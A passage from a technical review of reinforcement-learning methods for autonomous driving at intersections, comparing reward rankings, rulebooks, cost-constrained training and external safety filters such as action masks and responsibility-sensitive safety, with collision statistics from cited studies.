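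In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a simple reward: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. After 20 billion steps of self-play, they tested the policy alongside replayed recordings of human drivers in 10,000 nine-second scenes. The policy caused a collision in 2.1 percent of the scenes, and 23 percent of those collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, enough for a serious risk of injury.

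Part of the trouble was that the policy rushed, finishing its trips in 38 steps on average, because the discount factor implicitly rewards speed. If we assume, for illustration, a factor of 0.99 per step, reaching the goal in 38 steps is worth 0.68 and reaching it in 64 steps is worth 0.53. A car could therefore accept an extra crash risk of about 10 percent to finish in 38 steps and still match the expected return of the slower trip.

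The team kept the reward unchanged and added a penalty for departing from the behaviour of a second network, trained to imitate human drivers from 30 minutes of recordings. Trips then took 64 steps on average, and the rate of at-fault collisions fell to 0.7 percent. With three hours of recordings, the rate was 0.6 percent, and only 2 percent of the collisions were above 15 mph. But on the 200 hardest scenes, the rate was still between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. Some of these collisions are hard to avoid because the replayed drivers can't react to the car. *SPACeR* (2025) also identifies the gap between self-play and human behaviour as a main obstacle to using such policies on real roads.

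Perception is another obstacle. Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, and *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any on-board sensors can supply such data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains from images instead, which are closer to what a real car receives, but each step of experience then requires more computation.

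In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a Gigaflow-like system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, with a network about a tenth of the size and much less training. Their better policy collided in 2.2 percent of the recorded scenes, compared with 0.43 percent for Gigaflow, and they consider their collision rates too high for real roads. Their other network trained on 11 times as much simulated driving but collided in 4.3 percent of the scenes, so more experience was not enough by itself.

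Their data show that the weight on collisions affects behaviour. Each driver had a random collision weight between 0 and 1. Drivers with a weight under 0.1 were involved in 49 percent of the collisions, although only 19 percent of all pairs would include such a driver. When one driver in a pair had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference. This suggests that raising the ego vehicle's collision penalty has limited effect on crashes that other drivers cause.

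Sisask and colleagues also found that the collision penalty taught cars to avoid each other but not which one should give way. They set up 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line, where the two would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The cars never collided in the test, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters, and hiding the line from both cars changed the outcome only once.

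## Ranking safety above traffic rules, progress and comfort

In a weighted sum, enough extra progress can make up for any risk. A lexicographic ordering prevents this by using lower-ranked objectives only to choose among actions that are acceptable under the higher-ranked ones. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter affects a word's place only among words with the same first letter. In the strict form, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) works out mathematically, even a tiny gain in the first objective outweighs any gain in the second.

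Li and Czarnecki use a looser form called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. An action passes the safety test if its Q-value falls short of the safest action's by no more than an amount called the slack.

### How the car picks an action

The car has a separate Q-function for each objective and works through the objectives in order of importance. It starts with all its actions. For the top objective, it finds the highest Q-value and discards every action that scores more than the slack below it. The next objective then does the same with the actions that are left. If $A_{i-1}(s)$ is the set of actions that reach objective $i$ in state $s$, and $\delta_i$ is the slack, the set that objective $i$ passes on is

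$$A_i(s) = \left\{ a \in A_{i-1}(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \delta_i \right\}.$$

The best remaining action for each objective always passes that objective's test, so the car always has at least one action available. If several actions pass every test, the car picks one at random.

Here is an invented example with two objectives.

| Action | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
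| Brake | −0.02 | 0.2 |
| Hold speed | −0.10 | 0.6 |
| Accelerate | −0.60 | 0.9 |

With a safety slack of 0.2, the cut-off is −0.22. Braking and holding speed both pass, and holding speed is chosen because it makes more progress. With a slack of 0.05, the cut-off is −0.07 and only braking passes, so progress doesn't affect the choice. Accelerating fails in both cases, however much progress it makes. In a weighted sum that counted progress double, accelerating would score highest, with 1.2 against 1.1 for holding speed.

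### How the ranked values are learned

The ranking also changes the training. For objective $i$, the target is

$$r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a').$$

This is the usual Q-learning target, except that the maximum covers only the actions that the higher objectives allow in the next state. The progress values therefore leave out any reward the car could earn by accelerating into a gap when the safety test would reject that action. The top objective is learned by ordinary Q-learning. Once its values have converged, the second objective is learned the same way, with fewer actions available.

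Separate Q-functions also make exploration easier. A car that acts at random may rarely reach the intersection, where it would learn who has to yield. Li and Czarnecki's program can pick one objective to explore at each step. If it picks the traffic rules, the car takes a random action from those that passed the safety test, so it can experiment with yielding while driving fairly safely.

Each objective passes only a list of acceptable actions to the next, so an engineer can write some objectives by hand and train only the rest.

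### From a fixed threshold to slack

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, who brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 1998, used a fixed threshold and treated all actions whose value reached it as equally acceptable.

This method is flawed because a Q-value assumes the best possible behaviour from the next step on, but the threshold doesn't make the car behave that way. Suppose the top objective is to get across, going now is worth 0.9, and waiting one step is worth 0.81 because the car could still go afterwards. With a threshold of 0.5, both actions are good enough, so the car waits if waiting scores better on a lower-ranked comfort objective. The same choice recurs at every step, so the car never crosses, although it could have obtained 0.9 by going at any time. If the reward for crossing were 1,000 times larger and the threshold stayed the same, the car would lose 900 in the same way.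 Li and Czarnecki warn that the resulting policies "can be arbitrarily bad".

Measuring the slack from the best action puts a limit on the damage. Each choice gives up at most $\delta$ of the best attainable value, and later losses count for less because of the discount factor, so the total loss is at most

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the size of the rewards, but it is very loose for collisions. Li and Czarnecki trained with a slack of 0.2. At a discount factor of 0.8, this gives a bound of 1, which is the penalty for one collision. The bound rises to 2 at a discount factor of 0.9 and to 20 at 0.99. If the reward penalises only crashes, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound does not exclude any policy. To keep the loss below a tenth of a collision at a discount factor of 0.99, the slack would have to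 be under 0.001, which is probably much smaller than the network's error.

The losses can build up in practice too. Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a crossing car, and each further moment at the same speed makes a crash 20 percentage points more likely, even if the ego vehicle drives as safely as possible from then on. Each increase is within the slack, so the ego vehicle's actions always pass the safety test, but after five such moments a crash is certain.

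Safety rewards are never above zero, so a fixed threshold of −0.2 would also limit the loss to 0.2 per step and give the same bound. For the safety objective, the stronger argument for slack is that learned values are inaccurate. If the network overestimates all three safety values in the table by 0.5, they become 0.48, 0.40 and −0.10, and a fixed threshold of −0.2 allows the car to accelerate. A slack of 0.2 still rules out accelerating because it compares each action with the best one, which cancels any error that all the actions share, though not errors that differ between them.

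The 1998 method also cut off the values at the threshold during training, which made it very sensitive to noise. With a threshold of −0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, a network error of little more than 0.002 can make a perfectly safe action look unacceptable. Li and Czarnecki avoid this by learning the full values and applying the slack only when the car chooses an action.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) criticise both versions in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the Bellman equation does not hold for objectives with thresholds, so neither version has Q-learning's convergence guarantee. An earlier proof covers slack, but only when the slack is so small that the lower objectives have little influence on the choice of action. Tercan and Prabhu also use a small maze to show that a car whose top objective is to reach a goal can either ignore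 the second objective or never arrive.

Tercan and Prabhu list Li and Czarnecki's experiment among the successes of thresholding, reasoning that a collision penalty comes only at the end of an episode. The near-miss penalty doesn't fit that description, since it can apply at any step. Tercan and Prabhu cite earlier work in which thresholds failed for rewards of this kind because the method ignores rewards already received. A car that has just had three near misses therefore gets the same slack as one that has had none. Their replacement method adjusts the policy directly instead of learning Q-values. It reached 90 percent success in 7 of 10 training runs on one maze and 4 of 10 on another, so it is still some way from replacing thresholds on the road.

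### The experiment at a major and a minor road

Li and Czarnecki tested the ranking in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a traffic simulator. A major road crosses a minor road, and traffic on the minor road has to yield. In each episode the ego vehicle gets a random route through random traffic. SUMO's rule-based driver model, which is meant to resemble human driving, controls the other cars. In the simulator's simple physics, cars move as points and change lanes instantly.

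The car has four objectives, in this order:

1. **Valid lane changes.** A hand-written rule removes lane changes inside the intersection or towards a lane that doesn't exist.
2. **Safety.** This objective is learned from the penalties for crashes and near misses.
3. **Traffic rules.** This objective is also learned. Failing to yield costs 1, staying in the wrong lane for a turn costs up to 1, and failing to proceed with the right of way costs 0.02.
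4. **Comfort and speed.** A hand-written rule prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit and avoids lane changes and extreme actions.

Safety is therefore second on the list, but the objective above it only removes manoeuvres that no car should attempt.

The experiment compared three models. The first was a single deep Q-network trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. The other two used the ranking. For safety, the second had one Q-function for the whole scene, and the third took the minimum of the pairwise Q-functions. The first two trained for 30 hours and the third for 18, by which time it had converged. Each model then drove 1,000 random episodes.

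| Model | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranking | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranking and pairs | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Ranking and pairs, on a ring road | 3.5% | 0.4% | not applicable |

The car was not trained on the ring road, so it learned more than the layout of one junction. The pairwise model also needed only a sixth as many training steps as the ranking alone. It still crashed in about one of every 28 episodes, though an estimate from 1,000 episodes is accurate only to within about one percentage point.

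The weighted-sum model never learned an acceptable policy. Its violation rate was lower for a while during training than it was later, but videos showed that the car had achieved this by stopping abruptly in the middle of the road and waiting for all the traffic to clear. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights without much improvement. They accept that good weights may exist, but each new set requires retraining the car from scratch.

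The drop from 32.9 to 10.9 percent reflects other differences between the models as well as ranking. The ranked models also had two hand-written objectives, a separate network for each learned one, and exploration aimed at one objective at a time. The weighted-sum model had to learn everything at once, including which lanes exist. Li and Czarnecki also adjusted the ranked models' safety slack by hand on the training scenes before the test. This required no retraining, but tuning a weighted sum in the same way would, and so would take much more computation.

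The drop from 10.9 to 3.6 percent is better evidence that pairwise Q-functions help, because both models share the ranking and the hand-written rules. But no model combined pairwise Q-functions with a weighted sum. That combination might also have worked well, and the ranking may matter less than it appears to in the table.

### When ranking freezes the car

With no slack, the safety objective alone determines almost every action, because learned values are almost never exactly equal. The car then waits at the line whenever going carries any risk. Even on an empty road, a network error in the third decimal place can determine whether the car brakes or accelerates.

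Slack can get the car moving, but one fixed value may not suit all traffic. Suppose that in heavy traffic the best gap scores 0.25 worse than waiting. With a slack of 0.2, the car stays at the line for as long as the traffic lasts, however long the queue behind it. With a slack of 0.3, it goes, but it will also take the same risk on a quiet road where a perfectly safe gap would come ten seconds later.

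Choosing the slack, like choosing the weights, therefore means deciding how much extra risk is acceptable for the sake of crossing the intersection. The main improvement is that the slack caps the extra risk in any one decision, however much progress that decision would bring, whereas a weighted sum has no such limit.

In Li and Czarnecki's design, the penalty for hesitating does little to prevent freezing. The penalty is 0.02 per step, and the traffic-rule objective had a slack of 0.2 in training, so waiting one more step keeps the car well within the slack. The car crosses mostly because the last objective favors accelerating, and that preference takes effect only when accelerating is acceptable under the safety objective.

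### Partial orders and tolerances

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (not the theoretical paper of 2025), also warn that strict ranking can keep a car standing still for a negligible gain in clearance. They rank five objectives in this order: safety (collisions and leaving the road), near-miss risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Each objective has its own tolerance, which serves as slack.

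They also allow a partial order, in which some pairs of objectives are left unranked. For example, risk and lane keeping can both rank below safety and above progress, with no ranking between the two. If swerving is better for risk and staying in the lane is better for lane keeping, neither action eliminates the other, and progress can't be used to choose between them. If no other action eliminates them, both stay in the final set, from which the car picks at random. A total order that put risk above lane keeping would favour the swerve whenever the gain in clearance exceeded the tolerance.

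The network predicts a whole distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average. It represents the distribution by quantiles, so that $Z_k(a)$ might be the return that action $a$ exceeds nine times out of ten. For each objective, the program imagines an ideal action with the best value at every quantile, and scores each real action by its average distance from that ideal over $K$ quantiles:

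$$\text{score}(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| Z_k(a) - \max_{a'} Z_k(a') \right|.$$

One action beats another if its score is higher by more than the tolerance. Otherwise the next objective decides.

This comparison seems to reduce to the difference between two actions' average returns, even though it is computed from their full distributions. The ideal is at least as high as every action at every quantile, so each distance is the ideal minus the action. When the program subtracts one score from another, the ideal cancels, leaving only the difference between the average returns. The program rescales the returns first, but this doesn't change the conclusion if it uses one scale for all the quantiles of an objective, as the paper's description suggests. An action with a small chance of disaster can therefore tie with one that is mediocre but steady. The benefit probably comes from the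 ranking and from tolerances that adjust to the spread of the returns, not from the shape of the distributions.

The team trained the cars in CARLA to cross intersections without traffic lights, using a camera and a laser scanner, and tested them on three junctions not used in training. The table shows some of the results at three traffic densities. "Unfinished" is the share of drives in which the car did not succeed, collide or leave the road, presumably because it ran out of time.

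| Policy | Collisions at density 0.5 | Collisions at 0.75 | Collisions at 1.0 | Success at 1.0 | Unfinished at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% | 43.4% | 0.2% |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% | 45.5% | 0.1% |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 63.7% | 0.3% |
| Ranking at 0.2, not used in training | 13.6% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
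| Partial order, tolerance 0.2 | 16.1% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 64.2% | 0.1% |

Tightening the tolerance helped a lot, which supports ranking safety well above everything else. The partial order did about as well as the total order, as long as the program also used it in training. When the program did not, the collision rate at full density was 45.3 percent.

Abouelazm and colleagues call the third row their best version based on its success rate, which seems an odd criterion for a method that puts safety first. The fourth row has fewer collisions at every density, even if we add the cars that left the road. In that version, the car used the ranking to choose actions, but the training targets ignored it, and the car more often failed to finish. Including the ranking in training nearly eliminated the unfinished drives but apparently led to a few more crashes.

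The differences between those two versions at the higher densities are no larger than the variation between runs, and the weighted-sum figures vary by as much as 18 percentage points. All the versions are far too dangerous for real traffic, because they crashed on at least a third of the drives at full density.

### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a more general way to write down priorities. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a ranked set of rules, each of which gives a planned drive a violation score. The score is zero if the drive satisfies the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. Of two drives, the better one has the lower score on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ. If avoiding collisions ranks above obeying the speed limit, a drive that goes slightly over the limit but hits no one is better than one that gently hits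 a cyclist, regardless of their scores on lower-ranked rules.

In general, no fixed set of weights reproduces such a ranking. Suppose lower scores are better and the collision score counts a million times as much as the comfort score. A drive that scores 0.000001 higher on collision and 2 lower on comfort than another then has the better weighted sum, even though it ranks below the other drive. With a larger weight, the same error occurs at smaller differences in collision score. If the car chooses from a short fixed list of actions, some weight will be large enough, but training with very large weights has the variance problems described earlier.

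The usual way to follow a rulebook is to optimise the top rule first, then the second without making the first worse, and so on. Penlington and colleagues show that this can get stuck, using a scene built from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A jam blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and another car cuts in ahead and joins it. Moving to the free lane on the left would break only the lowest rule, lane keeping, and would improve the arrival time, which ranks higher. In 15 variants of the scene, the level-by-level planner stayed behind the jam every time, because standing still already satisfied the top rules and the planner settled there before arrival time had any influence.

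Their alternative keeps all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually increases the weight of the higher rules during the calculation. This planner changed lane in 14 of the 15 variants, and its drive was better by the rulebook's standard in 13. In one of the other two, it broke the speed limit for 0.2 seconds, and in the second, the cutting-in car pushed it onto the shoulder.

The weights in this test were far from a strict ranking. With the published settings, each rule has about 2.2 times the weight of the rule below it, so the top rule has only about 22 times the weight of the bottom one. The planner probably escapes the jam partly because the weights still let it give up a little safety for progress, and the shoulder case shows what that can lead to. The planner also optimises each drive afresh rather than following a learned policy, so its results don't carry over directly to reinforcement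 learning.

A learned value function can add foresight to a rulebook. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that checks the rules only over the next few seconds detects no problem until the car has no room left to get back into its lane, while a planner with foresight returns early. The same paper ranks a rule about traffic flow last, and allows a car to break lower-ranked rules for a time when it must do so to satisfy higher-ranked ones.

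The right order may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving with ranked objectives, gives the example of an ambulance driving against the flow of traffic, for which progress ranks above traffic rules. At a busy intersection, it gives a higher rank to rules that make the car's intentions clear, since hesitation confuses other drivers. This is a sensible answer to freezing, because a car that hesitates at the line can endanger other drivers as well as delay them. But someone has to decide which situation the car is in, and a mistake there gives the car the wrong ranking.

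### Training under a cost limit

Another approach keeps safety out of the reward and sets a limit on it. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total safety cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works as a penalty that the training program sets for itself. The policy learns to maximise $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, and after each round the program updates

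$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is one crash per 100 trips and the step size is 10. While the car crashes on 3 percent of trips, the penalty rises by 0.2 per round. If the rate drops to 0.5 percent, the penalty falls by 0.05 per round.

The engineer sets a limit on acceptable risk, which is easier to discuss than a penalty of 500,000. The limit also discourages freezing, because a car that is safer than the limit gains nothing from further caution and so takes more risk, up to the limit, to get across. It freezes only if no moving policy can meet the limit, because the penalty then keeps rising until standing still is the best option. However, the limit applies to the average over trips, so a policy can meet it and still drive dangerously in rare situations. For a limit of one crash in a million trips, the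 program also has to measure the crash rate that precisely, which brings back the problem of rare events.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried this at a simulated four-way intersection without lights, where cars turn left, turn right or go straight. They calculate the safety cost by forecasting every vehicle's path and checking for overlaps. Besides the Lagrange multiplier, their full method uses an attention network to weigh the surrounding vehicles and checks the predicted cost before each action. If the cost is above the limit, the program adjusts the action up to 50 times to bring it down. They count a car as frozen if it neither crashes nor arrives within 25 seconds.

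| Method | Collisions | Success | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety term in the reward | 13.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Lagrange multiplier only | 12.6% | 85.7% | 1.7% |
| Multiplier and corrected actions | 7.6% | 90.7% | 1.7% |
| Attention network only | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Full method | 1.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% |

The multiplier alone was hardly better than a safety term in the reward, and the difference was well within the variation between training runs. The attention network had a larger effect by itself than the multiplier and the corrections combined. This suggests that many crashes came from misreading the traffic, which no choice of objective can fix. Adding the safety parts to the attention network was a good trade-off, since it reduced collisions from 4.3 to 1.6 percent and made the car freeze on 0.5 percent of drives.

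Leng and colleagues divide the safety cost by the number of surrounding vehicles. A dangerous van counts for a tenth as much in a scene with nine harmless cars as it does alone, so a crowded intersection can look safer than a nearly empty one. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, also use an average in their cost, but add terms that offset this effect. For each pair of the ego vehicle and another road user, they multiply the probability of a collision by the expected harm, separately for each side. The cost combines the average of these risks, the differences between them, and the worst harm to anyone, and this last term doesn't shrink when harmless cars join the scene. Because the cost is nearly zero most of the time, with rare spikes, their program replays surprising moments more often in training.

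Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, give every surrounding road user its own costs and limits, which makes their design the closest of these to a pairwise reward. They tested it in CARLA at an intersection with traffic lights, in a deliberately difficult scene where a cyclist may run the red light, one car follows one metre behind the ego vehicle, and another drives alongside.

In this scene, the cost for the cyclist favours braking, while the cost for the car behind favours keeping up speed. Standard training adds up the adjustments for all the costs, so opposing ones partly cancel, and the policy can freeze or alternate between the two actions. Lian and colleagues measured the directions of these adjustments during ordinary Lagrangian training and found that some pairs of adjustments often conflicted.

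The method gives each cost a weight between 0 and 1 that changes from moment to moment. The weight is higher when the limit has been hard to meet, the current danger is high, or the road user has a high fixed priority. With a multiplier of 1 and no immediate danger, the weights are 0.5 for the cyclist, 0.18 for the car alongside and 0.12 for the car behind. The result is a soft ranking of road users within the safety objective. The weighting applies only during training, so the finished policy needs no extra computation.

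| Method | All collisions | With cyclist | With car behind | With car alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 44% | 36% | 0% | 8% |
| Ordinary Lagrange multipliers | 23% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| Weighted multipliers | 9% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Ordinary multipliers reduced crashes with the cyclist but introduced crashes with the car behind, as one would expect from a car that has learned to brake hard. The new method did much better overall, and it didn't do so by standing still, since it averaged 13.3 km/h against 11.2 km/h. Its ride was rougher, however. When the team gave all three road users the same low priority, collisions doubled to 18 percent, but that test also reduced the cyclist's weight from 0.5 to 0.12, which weakened the safety objective as a whole.

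Setting a limit during training does not guarantee that the trained car will respect it. In Lian and colleagues' settings, a collision carries a penalty of 50, and the limit on the penalty from collisions with each road user appears to be 0.1 per episode, which would allow one crash in 500 episodes. The trained car hit the cyclist, the car behind and the car alongside in 2, 3 and 4 percent of episodes respectively, which is 10 to 20 times the limit.

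## Enforcing safety outside the learned policy

Lian and colleagues trained a car under collision limits, but it still exceeded them by a factor of 10 to 20. Many engineers therefore add a separate component that blocks or changes the learned policy's dangerous choices before the car carries them out. The policy still sets the car's speed, how smoothly it drives and whom it lets past.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes three ways to enforce safety outside the learned policy. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one prepared in advance, such as full braking. Action projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, for example by slightly reducing an acceleration that is a little too high. All three need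 a forecast of what the other vehicles will do.

### Learned desires and a planner with hard constraints

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that a large collision penalty makes the reward too noisy to learn from, and they split the driving policy in two. The learned half produces what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the road in half-lane steps, and a label for every other vehicle. The label is "give way", "take way" or "offset" (keep a distance from that vehicle). Eight vehicles can be labelled in $3^8 = 6{,}561$ ways, so the program labels them one at a time, using the same network weights for each.

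The other half is a planner that involves no learning. It turns the desires into a path of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart, and each desire adds a cost. Suppose the ego vehicle would reach the point where two paths cross at time $t_e$ and the other vehicle at time $t_o$. The cost of a "give way" label is

$$\max(0,\; t_o - t_e + 0.5).$$

The cost is zero if the ego vehicle arrives at least half a second after the other vehicle, and 0.3 if it arrives only 0.2 seconds after. For "take way", the same costs apply to arriving before the other vehicle. The planner then picks the lowest-cost path that stays on the road and does not come close to any other vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time. These two requirements are hard constraints, so a bad desire can make the driving slow or inconsiderate, but the planner cannot break a constraint to make more progress.

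The constraints are only as reliable as the predicted paths, and the plan covers only one second. At 16 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.7 seconds and 21 m to stop. A path can therefore meet every constraint for one second and end where a crash is unavoidable. The paper also describes no fallback for when no path meets the constraints.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, where cars from two roads swap sides within 100 m. They used proprietary software and called the result a demonstration. They gave no collision figures, so the test shows that the design can work but not how safe it is.

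### Masking actions with a model checker

Bouton and colleagues also keep safety out of the learned part, but they calculate the danger of each action in advance. Their tool is a model checker, a program that works out how likely a system is to meet a stated requirement. Here the requirement is to reach the far side of the intersection without a collision. The program sets the probability $P$ to 1 in states where the car has arrived and to 0 in collision states, then repeats this update until the values settle:

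$$P(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} P(s',a').$$

This is value iteration with a probability in place of a reward. The mask keeps the actions with $P(s,a)$ above a threshold $\lambda$, and the car uses the learned Q-function to choose among them. If no action is above the threshold, the car takes the one with the highest $P(s,a)$.

For example, with a threshold of 0.9999, braking might have a probability of 0.99999, holding speed 0.99995 and accelerating 0.998. The mask removes accelerating, and the Q-function chooses between the other two. Since the mask handles collisions, the reward can be as simple as 1 for crossing the intersection.

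An earlier version of the mask shows most clearly where the safety comes from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) used that threshold of 0.9999 for a left turn without traffic lights and ran 10,000 simulations. The table shows the share of runs with a collision and the average number of time steps to cross.

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
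|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |
| Learning, no mask | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0.96%, 22.2 steps |
| Random actions, masked | 0%, 77.1 steps | 0%, 76.3 steps | 0%, 87.3 steps |
| Learning, masked | 0%, 17.2 steps | 0%, 22.4 steps | 0%, 28.5 steps |

A car that picked at random from the actions the mask permitted never crashed, so the mask alone kept it safe and learning only made it faster. The team could not get the same result by adjusting the collision penalty. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest unmasked policy that still crossed in reasonable time, and with a penalty of 5 the car never left its starting position.

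The paper's claim that the trained policy meets the threshold over the whole crossing is too strong. $P(s,a)$ assumes that the car takes the safest action at every later step, but the learned policy may take any permitted action. If the policy accepted a risk just under 1 in 10,000 at each of 28 steps, the total risk could approach 28 in 10,000. The experiment suggests that the actual risk was much lower, because it had no collisions in 10,000 runs, which would be unlikely if the rate were above about 3 in 10,000.

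Computing the mask requires transition probabilities for every driver and pedestrian on a grid of positions and speeds. The grid had 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. The ego vehicle and the car together have about 162,000 combinations of states, the ego vehicle and the pedestrian have 30,000, and all three have 23 million. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues solved the car and pedestrian problems separately, allowed only actions that passed in both, and used hard braking when none did.

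The later study by Bouton and colleagues solved the problem with 23 million states, which lets the mask account for a car that yields to a pedestrian. They tested it at a T-junction without stop signs, in five scenarios. One had a single car and noisy sensors, and another added an obstacle that hid the car. Two tested interaction with perfect sensors. In the first of these, the other car had to yield to a pedestrian. In the second, it was turning left and would yield if the ego vehicle moved first. The last had a stream of cars and pedestrians, noisy sensors and obstacles.

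The masked policies had no collisions across 10,000 simulations. In the four simpler scenarios, every policy took about the same time to cross. In the stream of traffic, the learned policies crossed about twice as fast as the hand-written rules, and the mask slowed them only slightly.

The program takes the lowest probability over all the small scenes, as it does with the Q-values. It falls behind real time when there are more than seven cars. Bouton and colleagues suggest running the calculations in parallel or deciding every half second, although a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m between those decisions.

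*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) uses a mask based on a forecast instead of a table, which takes less computation. It assumes that each other car keeps its speed, and surrounds the car's predicted position with a margin that grows with time. The ego vehicle waits at the line and can choose among three accelerations. The program simulates each one to the end of the turn and removes it if the ego vehicle's area overlaps any other car's. Computation grows in proportion to the number of cars. There were no collisions in 20,000 training simulations, and the team also ran the trained policy on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California.

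### Minimum gaps and right of way

Both masks depend on how drivers usually behave. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) instead derives minimum gaps from limits on how badly a driver may reasonably behave, an approach called responsibility-sensitive safety. It is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but the car can still be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop the others from driving into it.

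For one car behind another, the worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows while the rear car is still speeding up. Let the rear car have speed $v_r$ and the front car $v_f$. The rear car accelerates at up to $a$ during a response time $\rho$, then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The minimum gap is the difference between their stopping distances, or zero if that is negative:

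$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

For two cars travelling at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s and $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the gap must be at least 26 m. The rule therefore forbids tailgating at 2 m, whereas a time-to-collision penalty is zero there because both cars are moving at the same speed. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within the response time, at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again.

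The check considers one pair of vehicles at a time. Each surrounding vehicle places an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest limit. The limits never conflict, because no rule requires a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it. In the earlier example of a car caught between two others, the car would brake for the one ahead. The driver behind would be responsible for avoiding a rear-end crash, but the car may still be hit.

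At a crossing, neither car is simply behind the other, so the model uses priority and timing. A pair of vehicles is safe if any one of these conditions holds:

- The vehicle without priority can still stop before the other's route, even if it accelerates throughout its response time.
- One vehicle is ahead, and if it brakes hard, the other can stay behind it.
- The periods in which the two vehicles could reach any shared point do not overlap.

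In the three-car example, the ego vehicle was 28 m from the conflict zone at 10 m/s, and car A was coming from the right. With the same settings as before, the ego vehicle needs 20.4 m to stop, so if car A has priority, the ego vehicle can travel another 7.6 m before it has to respond. If the ego vehicle has priority, it may drive on, and car A must be able to stop. But if car A fails to brake, the ego vehicle must still avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another one. Similarly, a green light gives a car priority, but the car must still brake for someone stuck in the intersection.

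Engineers still build on these rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that they prevent collisions along a lane, though not sideways. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies them only from the ego vehicle's side, since that vehicle's engineers do not control the other drivers. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses the stopping distance to limit the throttle and brake commands of a learned driving policy.

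### Barrier filters and fallback stops

A control barrier function can act as a filter on the policy's actions. If an action would shrink the safety margin too fast, a small optimisation replaces it with the closest acceleration and steering that would not. The filter can therefore adjust an action slightly, whereas a mask can only permit or forbid it.

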